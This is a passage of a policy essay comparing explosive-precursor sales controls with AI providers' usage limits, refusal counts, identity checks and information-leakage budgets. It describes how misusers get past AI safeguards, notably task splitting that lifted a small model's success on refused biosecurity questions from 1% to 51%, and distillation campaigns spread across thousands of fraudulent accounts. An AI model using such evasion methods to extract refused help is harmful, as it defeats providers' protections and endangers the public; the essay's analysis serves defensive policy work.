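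The seller writes the quantity supplied on the buyer's licence, so a single record covers purchases from different shops. This works without a central database, at least for people who hold only one licence. But the total matters less here than the interview, the expert's opinion and the background check that came before the first purchase.

### Reporting odd purchases

Sellers have to consider all the circumstances of a sale, and the regulation lists some warning signs. A customer may be vague about what the chemical is for, refuse to show identification, want an unusual quantity or combination of chemicals, or pay with a large amount of cash. None of these proves bad intent, since many people pay in cash and a beginner at a hobby may be vague because they don't know much about it.

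A European seller may refuse a suspicious sale but must report it within 24 hours either way, with the customer's identity if possible. This avoids a problem in Indiana and Tennessee, where automatically blocking pseudoephedrine sales deprived the police of leads. More false alarms are also acceptable with reports than with refusals, because a report alone doesn't stop an innocent customer from buying the product, and the customer may never notice it.

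The first law had worked badly online. EU Reporter's *Entry into force of more stringent rules for explosives* notes that the new one makes the rules the same for online and offline purchases. The new law also requires online marketplaces, the websites on which other companies sell, to tell sellers about their obligations and to have reasonable procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious transactions. Marketplaces are not liable under the regulation for transactions that these procedures miss.

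That is a sensible compromise, but an online order gives a seller less to go on. A shop assistant can ask a question and notice if the customer struggles to answer. An online seller sees an address, a payment and a list of goods, and the customer may be buying the remaining items from another site.

The rules have changed little since. The Commission can adjust the limits for restricted chemicals and add chemicals to the list that sellers must report. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023), it did neither between July 2019 and October 2023. It considered some new substances and decided that none needed adding, though it said the threat from homemade explosives remained high. The regulation required it to complete a full evaluation by 2 February 2026.

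### Business customers and the Norway attack

Hübelbauer wrote with that evaluation in mind and thinks the main gap is in the checks on businesses. A private customer in Austria needs an expert's certificate and a clean record, whereas a cleaning company or a farmer needs no licence. The seller checks a business customer's identity document, company details and stated use, then judges whether that use fits the customer's business. The seller doesn't have to repeat the check if it was done within the past year and the new order is consistent with earlier ones.

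This moves the decision from a public authority to a shopkeeper. The authority can search criminal records, whereas the shopkeeper can look up a company's tax number on a Commission website but cannot tell whether an identity card is genuine. Sellers must keep records of these sales for 18 months, compared with ten years for commercial explosives.

Better document checks would catch impostors, but not a person with a real business and a hidden purpose. In July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, set off a bomb outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. *Introduction* (2018), the opening chapter of a study by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, records that he had bought ammonium nitrate under the pretence of farming.

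Breivik had registered a farming business and rented a farm, so a supplier who asked what the fertiliser was for would have heard a plausible answer. A purchase limit would not have helped much either, because farmers buy fertiliser in bulk and a limit low enough to stop him would also have blocked their ordinary purchases.

Months before the attack, customs officers had given Norway's security service a different kind of warning, a list of people who had ordered chemicals from abroad. Breivik was on it because of one small order, but the service had not investigated him by July. An official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in 2012 that the service could have learned of him before the attack, but did not say that it could have prevented the attack. Anyone who receives such a list faces the base-rate problem described above, because nearly everyone on it is harmless and checking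 each name takes time away from other work.

### A report that led to an arrest

In Texas the same year, reports from two companies led to an arrest before an attack took place. On 1 February 2011 Carolina Biological Supply, a North Carolina company, told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student living in Lubbock. The freight company due to handle the delivery was also suspicious and contacted the police. FBI agents searched his flat and email, found plans for a bomb and lists of possible targets, and arrested him on 23 February. A jury convicted him in 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he is serving a life sentence.

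According to the US Department of Justice, Aldawsari had bought other precursors two months earlier. Those sales did not lead to an investigation, but one odd order was later enough to make the FBI look at everything else he had been doing. The supplier only had to notice that something was wrong and tell people who had the power to investigate, without working out his plan or seeing his other purchases.

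Both companies acted without a European-style duty to report, so the case is good evidence that sellers' reports can work but much weaker evidence that a law requiring them adds anything. It is also only one case, and nobody knows how many similar orders went through because the customer gave a more convincing explanation.

Some attackers never deal with a seller. In August 2024 Austrian police, with help from foreign intelligence services, foiled an attack planned for Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna. The 19-year-old main suspect had allegedly stolen chemicals from a former workplace, though the police confirmed only that they had found chemicals and equipment at his home. The European duty to report thefts might have produced a lead in a case like this, but only if the employer noticed that the chemicals were missing.

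### The United States

American federal rules have focused on large stocks of chemicals and left small purchases mostly unregulated. In 2007 Congress had the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that required high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals against theft and attack. The programme did not restrict what customers could buy in shops.

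A year later Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the material used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The department's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* describes a plan that resembled a licence. Every buyer and seller would apply for a registration number, and the department would screen each applicant against its terrorist database. Sellers would have to refuse anyone without a valid number and photo identification, unless that person was acting for a registered buyer. They would also have to report thefts and keep records for two years.

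The scheme would probably have given a number to a buyer like Breivik, who had a farm and no record of terrorism, because screening against a list of known or suspected terrorists catches only people already on the list. The scheme might still have deterred some buyers, and it would have given investigators a single place to look.

The department never completed the rule. By 2018 the process had been in dispute for almost a decade, and several states had restricted ammonium nitrate in different ways. One state regulator's evidence suggested that these differences could confuse sellers and buyers and undermine neighbouring states' efforts.

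The facility programme then lapsed as well, on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted almost unanimously that month to extend it, but the Senate did not act in time. Since then the department has had no power under the programme to inspect sites, enforce their security plans or require them to have staff screened for links to terrorism. Two years later, Congress had not revived it. Companies can keep their protections voluntarily, and many probably do, since they have their own reasons to avoid thefts and explosions.

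The country therefore relies largely on state laws and voluntary reports to oversee sales in shops. The FBI contacts retailers such as pool and beauty suppliers, and the federal firearms and explosives agency works with farm suppliers. Some trade associations said more than 90% of businesses in their industries took part in their security programmes. But those figures mostly cover manufacturers, distributors and farm businesses, and the National Academies found far less oversight of ordinary retail and online sales.

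### Four strategies compared

The department commissioned the National Academies' study in 2016, while its own rule was stalled. The study's policy chapter, *Assessing Possible Control Strategies* (2018), compares four ways of controlling retail sales. Three would put a new restriction on private buyers: a ban, a licence or a register. Businesses that showed evidence of their status would be exempt. The fourth, "business as usual plus", would add no restriction and would rely on training, reporting, record-keeping and inspections.

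The committee gave each of the three restrictions the same supporting measures, including a purchase limit and a right to refuse suspicious sales, so that only the main control differed. It then ranked them on one benefit or drawback at a time. The table gives the main rankings.

| | Ban | Licence | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping chemicals from attackers | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Tracking and connecting purchases | Worst | Best | Middle |
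| Early warning from vetting buyers | None | Yes | None |
| Cost of running the scheme | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Cost to law enforcement | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Lost sales and legitimate use | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

A ban produces the least information because it stops the most purchases. A licence allows more sales and links each one to a vetted person. The committee ranked licences above registers for tracking because it preferred a smaller number of detailed records to a larger number of thin ones. A register did not beat a licence on any of the benefits, but it was cheaper to run and inconvenienced fewer ordinary buyers.

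These rankings came from discussion among experts. The committee had no measurements of how many attackers each strategy would stop, and it could say which of two options was better on a given point but not by how much. It refused to combine the rankings into a single score because that would have required deciding how to weigh a prevented purchase against a hobbyist's lost time. It concluded that no option was best on every point.

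The committee did not rank "business as usual plus" against the other options, but thought that training and reporting could improve security somewhat without new restrictions. The Texas case supports that view. But volunteers are less dependable than people with a legal duty, and the committee expected retailers to take mandatory measures more seriously.

The National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018) recommends focusing first on retail sales, especially online sales. Every chemical in the study committee's highest-priority group was available online. The committee also worried about people who bought different chemicals from different sellers. It thought that knowing about such combinations could be important in preventing bombings, but it had no guidance on how to detect them.

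Buying explosive precursors separately is the closest parallel in the chemical world to task splitting. Counting purchases of one product doesn't show that someone is combining several, and each seller may see only one harmless part. Regulators can at least list the chemicals to watch, but AI providers have no equivalent list of questions because people can phrase and divide a task in countless ways.

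### Switching materials and weapons

The committee wanted controls to cover many chemicals at once because attackers had got around narrower ones. In Northern Ireland, the authorities restricted individual chemicals in response to particular circumstances, but the Provisional IRA changed its methods and kept causing the same amount of damage.

The committee sorted 28 chemicals into three priority groups. It warned that chemicals in the lower groups could move up at any time, and advised governments to keep reviewing the list. This approach has a limit, because a longer list covers more ordinary products and inconveniences more innocent customers.

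European data show the same kind of shift. In the Commission's 2023 report, Europol is quoted as saying that jihadists' use of one well-known homemade explosive had continued to fall, while their use of a different kind had continued to rise. The Commission had already suggested in 2018 that terrorists were developing new techniques at least partly to get around the restrictions. Restrictions can also push attackers away from homemade explosives altogether. In the United States, a substantial majority of explosives incidents involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks material, which precursor rules don't cover.

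An attacker who can't get precursors may also give up on bombs and use another weapon. The committee mentions knives, firearms and vehicles, and does not assume that such a switch would make things better. The new weapon might do less damage than a bomb or more, and if it did more, the control would have made matters worse. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, more than the 32 killed in the Brussels bombings four months earlier.

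There is no evidence that restrictions on chemicals led to the Nice attack, and a typical knife attack probably kills fewer people than a well-made bomb would. A rule that pushes attackers towards knives may therefore save lives even if it doesn't reduce the number of attacks. The rule's value depends on what people do when they can't get what they first wanted, which is very hard to observe.

The committee expected a ban to cause the most displacement because it was the hardest of the three restrictions to get around. A register would probably cause the least, since many attackers could sign it. So a lack of displacement may be a bad sign, because it could mean that the control has not hindered attackers.

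### Whether the rules have reduced attacks

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) uses a public database to chart terrorist attacks with explosives in the EU from 1970 to 2016. The number of attacks fell from the late 1990s until 2012 and then began to rise. The first EU regulation on explosive precursors did not apply until September 2014, so it cannot explain the fall. Deaths from such attacks rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, just after the regulation took effect.

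It would be unfair to blame the rules for that rise, because the Islamic State group was organising and inspiring attacks in Europe in those years. There might have been more bombings if the chemicals had been easier to buy, but there was no comparison group to test this. Economists could compare American states because the states restricted pseudoephedrine on different dates and the police found thousands of labs. The EU set a common starting date for its members, and bombings were too rare for the remaining differences between countries to reveal much about the rules' effect.

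Some arithmetic shows how serious this is. Suppose the true rate of bombings stays at 11 a year, the number for 2024, and that each is independent of the others. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, the chance of seeing exactly k bombings in a year is then

P(k) = e^(−11) × 11^k / k!

The yearly count would then be between 5 and 18 about 97% of the time, so a drop from 11 bombings one year to 7 the next would give a government almost no evidence about whether its policy worked.

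Suppose a new rule prevents a quarter of bombings, so that the rate falls from 11 a year to 8.25. Over n years before the rule and n years after it, the difference between the two yearly averages has a standard error of √((11 + 8.25)/n). The true difference of 2.75 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n is about 10. So even with ten years of data on each side, a study would detect the effect only about half the time. This also assumes that nothing else affecting terrorism changed in those twenty years, which is very unlikely.

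The National Academies committee also pointed out that an absence of attacks doesn't prove a control worked, since attacks are rare anyway and terrorists may have chosen to do something else. Much of the useful evidence is also secret. The Commission's assessment leaves out details of incidents because publishing them might expose weak points or harm investigations.

Governments can more easily measure whether the controls work as designed. In Britain and some EU countries, officials pose as customers and try to buy restricted chemicals, then tell the shop how it did. The committee suggested using such tests, along with inspections and participation rates, to evaluate the programmes. The tests can show how often shops ask the right questions, but not how often a determined attacker would answer them convincingly.

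## What a limit on an AI account can count

A pharmacy counts grams of pseudoephedrine because the amount of methamphetamine someone can make depends on how many grams they have. An AI provider has no unit that fits misuse so well. It can count requests, text or money, which are easy to measure but have little to do with harm. It can also count requests on sensitive subjects, or refusals and warnings. These are more closely related to harm, but only if the provider recognises a suspicious request when it arrives.

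### The published limits

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which covers customers of the Claude API, caps requests per minute, tokens read and written per minute, and dollars spent per calendar month. OpenAI's *Rate limits* has much the same structure, and Google also counts requests per day for its Gemini models. The table gives the limits in late November 2026 for Claude Fable and for OpenAI's Astra, the two companies' strongest general models.

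| Provider and tier | Monthly spending | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 read, 100,000 written |
| Anthropic, Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 read, 300,000 written |
| Anthropic, Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 read, 800,000 written |
| OpenAI, Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI, Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
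| OpenAI, Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40,000,000 |

All three companies give abuse as one reason for their limits. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits than these until they have a record of use, partly to prevent fraud. But OpenAI's example of abuse is flooding the service to overload it, and the other reasons are fair sharing, steady performance and protecting customers from accidental bills.

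The details also suggest that the limits are mostly for managing capacity and billing. OpenAI automatically raises a customer's monthly spending limit as they buy more credit, from $500 after $5 in total purchases to $200,000 after $500. A pharmacy's limit on pseudoephedrine, by contrast, doesn't rise as a customer buys more.

Anthropic's token limit also leaves out text that the system has recently processed and stored, which takes much less computing power to read again. A customer with a limit of two million tokens a minute who draws 80% of the text from storage can process ten million. This is a sensible way to share out computing power, but the amount a text requires is unrelated to how dangerous the text is.

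Both companies apply these limits to organisations. A developer whose app has a thousand users counts as one customer, so OpenAI advises developers to set their own daily, weekly or monthly cap for each user, and to cut off or review anyone who exceeds it. The caps are meant to guard against "automated and high-volume misuse", the kind that a volume limit can hinder.

### Misuse that needs volume

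A fraudster who keeps up fake conversations with thousands of victims needs the model to write every reply, so the number of requests grows with the number of victims. The same is true of somebody who fills social media with comments that must all differ, or a company that copies a rival's model by collecting its answers in bulk. A cap makes each of them buy more accounts or take more time, a burden like the one on an organiser of smurfs.

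Even then, the cap limits only the work the model does. A fraudster may need just one convincing email from the model, which the provider counts as one request, and can then send it to a million people with ordinary mailing software.

Other misuse takes only a few requests. Somebody who understands most of a technical process may be missing only a few steps. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which left one person dead and seven injured. The perpetrator had used ChatGPT beforehand and reportedly asked, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Questions like that don't take many requests, though it is unclear how much the answers helped him.

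It is less clear whether counting helps with hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and counted how many different attack techniques its user had asked for help with. The correlation between the two was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The one campaign they describe as scoring 100, an espionage operation against governments and critical infrastructure, involved 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users had.

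The spies stood out because they had built a system in which an AI agent carried out much of the operation by itself. Guru and colleagues counted techniques, not requests. An automated break-in probably makes a great many requests, but legitimate customers also send hundreds of them through Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent that about 80% of the banned users had used.

### Twelve calls and a day's programming

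Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, measured how much a small number of requests can extract from a stronger model. They wrote fifty multiple-choice questions on biosecurity that heavily safeguarded models mostly refuse and small open-weight models get wrong. A small model tried to answer them by task splitting, making at most twelve calls to a stronger model per question. Asking GPT-5 directly produced the right answer about 1% of the time. Task splitting with GPT-5 as the stronger model produced it 51% of the time, while a small model working alone did little better than guessing.

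Twelve calls are normal for a coding agent. Given one instruction, it may open a file, run a test and change a line, calling the model again after each step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded the everyday work of 43 developers and found an average of 8.8 model calls per instruction and about 82 per session. A few very long sessions raise the per-session average, but in half of all sessions the agent made at least 15 calls on its own initiative.

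Daily figures are harder to find, but they can be roughly estimated. According to Anthropic, Claude Code costs companies about $13 per developer per day of use, and less than $30 for 90% of users. Zhu and colleagues put the average call at $0.11, which suggests about 120 calls on an average day. The two figures come from different groups of users, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) analyses one heavy user of Claude Code who made 54,170 calls in about four months, or roughly 450 a day.

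*AgentLogs* (2026) covers a much larger collection of sessions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agents averaged 45.6 tool calls (actions such as opening a file) per session. That is about 38 model calls if they made 1.2 tool calls per model call, as in Zhu and colleagues' data.

| Activity | Calls to the model |
|---|---|
| One benchmark question | Up to 12 |
| Average agent session on GitHub | About 38 (estimate) |
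| Average session among the 43 developers | About 82 |
| Average developer's day | About 120 (estimate) |
| One heavy user's day | About 450 |
| A hundred benchmark questions | Up to 1,200 |

A limit of 11 calls a day would keep a user from finishing a single benchmark question until at least the next day, but it would also stop the average programmer partway through the second instruction. A limit of 450 would not affect the heavy user but would allow 37 benchmark questions a day, and no limit in between would separate the two kinds of use.

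Answering one multiple-choice question is a long way from a real attack, which might require hundreds of answers as well as materials and practical skill. But a hundred questions at twelve calls each would take ten days at the average developer's rate, or under three at the heavy user's, and someone planning an attack can probably wait that long.

Changing what the limit counts doesn't help either. The average session in Zhu and colleagues' data involved about 13 million tokens of input, because the agent resends the whole history with every call. Twelve short questions and their answers, at 1,000 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, total 24,000 tokens. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for recent Claude Opus models, they would cost about 36 cents, so a $500 monthly cap would cover nearly 1,400 such sets. Measured by tokens or money, the misuser looks like one of the lightest customers.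 A provider could ignore the agent's automatic calls and count only the instructions that a person types, but the developers averaged about nine of those per session, which is close to the misuser's twelve questions.

### Counting suspicious requests

Providers also count requests that look dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Developers can attach a code to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person rather than the whole organisation. At present, OpenAI may block individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

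Cybersecurity has similar thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers who exceed them may temporarily lose access to the most capable hacking models. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also links warnings for API customers to the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, and repeated violations can lead to a ban.

Counting refusals is much better than counting requests per minute, since a programmer can make thousands of ordinary calls without adding to the refusal count. It can also detect some task splitting. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered only 48% of the harmless-looking parts, so many of the attempts would have produced several refusals.

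The count is still a poor guide to who is dangerous, because people who work on a sensitive subject ask about it most. A virologist might send fifty sensitive questions in a week, while a misuser who needs only three answers might send three. A threshold low enough to catch the misuser would also catch the virologist. OpenAI accepts that its cybersecurity safeguards may sometimes flag legitimate research, and it offers reviewed access to people who need more.

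There is little public evidence on how often such counts are right. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The total covers bans for every reason, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so it doesn't show how many users were misusing the service. Most banned users never appealed, so the reversals don't give the false-alarm rate either.

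OpenAI has considered relying less on running counts. Its *Cyber Safety*, written for an earlier coding model, describes a plan to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. That would lock out fewer legitimate customers but miss tasks split across several requests. OpenAI's rules for its newer cybersecurity models still include account-level thresholds.

### How information differs from a chemical

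Even if a provider found the right requests to count, the limit would work less well than a limit on a chemical, because a chemical runs out.

A methamphetamine producer who needs 100 grams of pseudoephedrine a month, with a limit of nine grams per buyer, needs twelve buyers every month. The limit costs the producer money for as long as production continues, and every new batch brings another chance of arrest. Someone who needs 1,200 answers from an AI and is limited to 120 a day can collect them all in ten days. After that, the limit has no effect, however often the person uses the answers.

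A cap of L grams per period limits a single buyer to L/N batches per period if each batch takes N grams. If a harmful act requires N answers, a cap of L answers per period delays the first act by N/L periods but does not delay the second act.

People can also copy answers for free and pool them. Smurfs have to hand over boxes or cash, which takes time and gives the police something to seize. Ten people who each collect a tenth of the answers only have to share a file, which they can also pass to others who have never used the model. Anthropic's spending cap resets on the first of the month and its per-minute allowances refill continuously, so a patient customer can keep adding to the answers they already have.

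The contrast is weaker for some kinds of help. Details of a software flaw lose much of their value once the maker fixes it, so a delay of ten days could matter. Someone attempting difficult laboratory work can't collect all the answers in advance, because they don't know what will go wrong. An agent that breaks into a network supplies labour more than information. Each new target takes new work, so a limit keeps hindering it much as a limit on pseudoephedrine hinders a producer. Volume limits probably do most against skilled misuse here, though they would have to be far tighter than 4,000 requests a minute.

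### A budget for harmful information

If the harm lies in what a person learns, a provider could try to limit that directly. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) formally defines how much harmful information a model has released, and the amount depends on what the asker already knew.

Take a harmful question with one correct answer. Let p₀ be the probability that the asker gives to that answer before using the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Then

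leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Someone who starts with four equally likely options and ends up 90% sure of the right one has gained 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25), or about 1.7 bits. An expert who was already 90% sure and stays there has gained nothing. The definition therefore accounts for uplift, since a model leaks only what the person did not already have.

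The formula multiplies the logarithm by p₁ to separate useful gains from trivial ones. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but only the first provides an answer the asker can act on. The formula gives about 2.9 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second.

When a question has several harmful answers, Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage for each and average the total over the replies the model might give. A safeguard meets a budget of ε (epsilon) over k exchanges if this average leakage is at most ε even in the worst case. The worst case is the most revealing set of k questions, asked by whichever person on the provider's list of possible askers would gain most from them.

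A provider that sees each conversation separately can enforce a budget only for one exchange at a time. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total is then limited by

total leakage ≤ k × ε + dependence

where ε is now the budget for a single exchange. The dependence term covers any connection between the replies beyond what the asker already knew. In the simplest case it is zero and the limits just add up. To keep the total under one bit, a safeguard would have to hold each exchange to 1/12 of a bit over twelve exchanges, and to less than a thousandth of a bit over 1,200.

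This gives usage limits a clearer purpose, because they cap k. A cap alone guarantees nothing, since one exchange could reveal everything. Combined with a safeguard that actually limits how much each exchange leaks, it would limit the total leakage.

Privacy research has a similar history. Data holders used to assume that removing names from records protected people, until researchers showed that the remaining details could identify individuals when combined or matched with other data. Differential privacy, a method from 2006, adds controlled random noise to each answer from a database so that no answer reveals much about any one person. Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety researchers will make the same change, from judging each answer separately to limiting what all the answers reveal together.

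The difficulty is that ordinary users want information too. Glukhov and colleagues measure a reply's usefulness to an ordinary user in bits as well, and show that a safeguard with budget ε limits it as follows:

usefulness ≤ ε + the smallest value of (U + R)

U is the information the ordinary user wants that knowing the answer to the harmful question would not provide. R is the information in the reply that would steer a misuser towards a permitted answer. The smallest value is the minimum of U + R across all the harmful questions and askers that the safeguard has to cover.

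A hospital pharmacist and a poisoner may both want to know which common medicines are dangerous together. Anyone who has the poisoner's answer also has the pharmacist's, so U is about zero. Unless R is large, the pharmacist can then learn little more than the budget allows. Knowing the poisoner's answer doesn't help with a question about baking bread, so U is large and the safeguard need not restrict what the user learns about baking.

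Because the formula takes the smallest value, adding a harmful question to the list can lower the ceiling on usefulness but never raise it. Longer lists of controlled explosive precursors have the same drawback.

Nobody could run this budget exactly. Glukhov and colleagues could measure leakage in their experiments because the asker was a model answering multiple-choice questions, so they could read its probabilities before and after. A provider can't read a customer's probabilities. It would also need a list of harmful questions with answers, and a way to weight them, because the formula scores learning a minor secret the same as learning a catastrophic one. None of the limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish works this way. OpenAI's count of high-risk requests is the closest, a crude version in which each suspicious request uses up some of an unstated allowance.

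A limit on how much information a person can get from an AI would have to apply across all of that person's accounts, since someone with ten accounts could otherwise collect ten times as much.

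## Identity checks and the cost of extra accounts

A provider can apply one limit to all of a person's accounts only if it knows they belong to the same person. Banks have dealt with this problem for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify their customers and monitor their activity. AI companies have begun to borrow parts of these rules, mostly for accounts that already look suspicious. The main evidence on how well limits work against someone with many accounts comes from Anthropic's 2026 description of several campaigns to copy its models.

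### How a bank gets to know a customer

An American bank starts by asking a customer for a name, address, date of birth and identification number. It then checks the answers against a passport or driving licence, or against other records. If the customer is a company, a rule that FinCEN issued in 2016 usually requires the bank to also identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it.

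Next, the bank assesses the risk by working out what the account is for and what normal activity would look like. A florist, for example, might expect to deposit $3,000 in cash a week. The bank then monitors the account for as long as it is open, and if the florist starts to deposit $60,000 a week, the bank has to consider whether to report it.

Checking documents does little to stop smurfs, because their licences are genuine. A bank is more likely to catch them if it compares the activity with the person and notices, for example, that a student with a part-time job is moving large sums.

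Banks do all this at great expense, and criminals still launder money through them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure leaves out any crime that know-your-customer (KYC) rules deter and any later convictions they help to secure, but it is a reason not to expect too much from the same rules elsewhere.

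An AI company usually knows less about its customers than a bank does. Many customers give an email address and perhaps a phone number and a payment card, but never say what they want the model for, so the company has little to compare their activity with.

### Why one party can appear as many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur asked whether members of a network who know one another only through the messages they send can tell if two names belong to two parties or to one.

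One approach is to require work for each name, such as solving a hard puzzle within a set time. If the weakest honest member can solve one puzzle in that time, a party with ρ times as much computing power can solve ρ puzzles, rounded down, and pass as that many members. The network also has to set all the puzzles at once, or the same party can solve them one after another and collect as many names as it likes.

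Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because a party with enough false names can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that one party can always appear as many unless a trusted authority issues the identities or unrealistic assumptions hold, such as every member having nearly equal resources.

AI companies can check identity using credentials that others issue, including phone numbers, payment cards and government IDs. But a person can hold several phone numbers and cards, and criminals steal or forge all of these credentials. So an identity check adds a cost to each account but doesn't limit anyone to one account.

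Douceur's puzzle result suggests a limit on how much an identity check can add to the cost of an extra account. A provider that wants students and small firms as customers has to keep the check cheap enough for them, so an organisation with 10,000 times a student's budget can afford roughly 10,000 accounts.

### The model-copying campaigns

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from doing it with Claude and does not sell access in China. Because distillation takes an enormous number of answers, usage limits should hinder it more than any other kind of misuse.

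Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The campaigns then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. At the campaign's peak, the operators ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

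Alibaba's operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because all three bought access from the same suppliers.

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported an earlier count with a different number of accounts. Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two counts cover overlapping periods, so their totals can't be added together.

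The last column of the table gives the average number of exchanges per account per day. These averages are low, but some accounts were probably much busier than others.

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Under 860 |
| Alibaba, 45 days from April to June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
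| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

Except for Xiaomi's, each row covers only some of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to that company. For example, Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, and over 3 million for Zhipu during the ten days in the table. If the same 273 accounts made all of Zhipu's exchanges, each averaged about 1,100 a day.

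### What limit would have caught them

The request limits that Anthropic published in November would not have caught even the busiest of these accounts. The lowest tier for Claude Fable allows 4,000 requests a minute, so an account that sends 860 requests a day could send them all in 13 seconds.

The monthly spending cap is a slightly bigger obstacle. At the prices used earlier for the twelve short questions, one short exchange costs about three cents, so an account sending 860 a day would reach a $500 cap in 19 days, or sooner if the exchanges were longer. But the operators could then switch to another of the many accounts they evidently had.

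A much tighter limit would have restricted ordinary users. The average developer makes an estimated 120 calls a day, and the heavy user described earlier made about 450. A limit of 500 a day would affect neither, and would have forced Alibaba's operators to use 6,000 accounts on their peak day instead of about 3,500. If they had been able to run all 25,000 accounts from the earlier count at once, they could have reached the same peak with 120 exchanges per account, which matches the estimate for an average developer.

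A usage limit hardly makes sense against the Moonshot accounts, which averaged fewer than six requests a day. To hinder them, a provider would have to cut customers off after five a day.

Anthropic found the campaigns through monitoring rather than through the per-account limit. The evidence included technical traces that linked the accounts and repetitive prompts across them. The limit failed to control volume even in the case that suited it best.

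### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic made these attributions itself. In February it said it had based them on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that partners had seen the same actors in some cases. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls against China, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Researchers disputed a similar claim in July, citing a lack of evidence after US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models to build its Kimi K3, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September report is far more detailed, but Anthropic is itself the accuser.

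Two days into the same week, three US agencies, including the FBI, had issued an advisory making similar accusations against six Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the campaigns. The advisory cites the AI industry's disclosures about account networks, so it is only partly independent support.

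Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter, but China's Ministry of Commerce has replied on the companies' behalf. The ministry flatly rejected the accusation against Moonshot and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and accused Washington of a double standard.

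A test of usage limits depends less on who ran the accounts than on whether the accounts were working together. Anthropic could have named the wrong company and still be right that they were. The figures in the table would mean much less if it had wrongly grouped unrelated customers, but thousands of strangers are unlikely to have moved to new accounts together after a ban.

### The market in accounts

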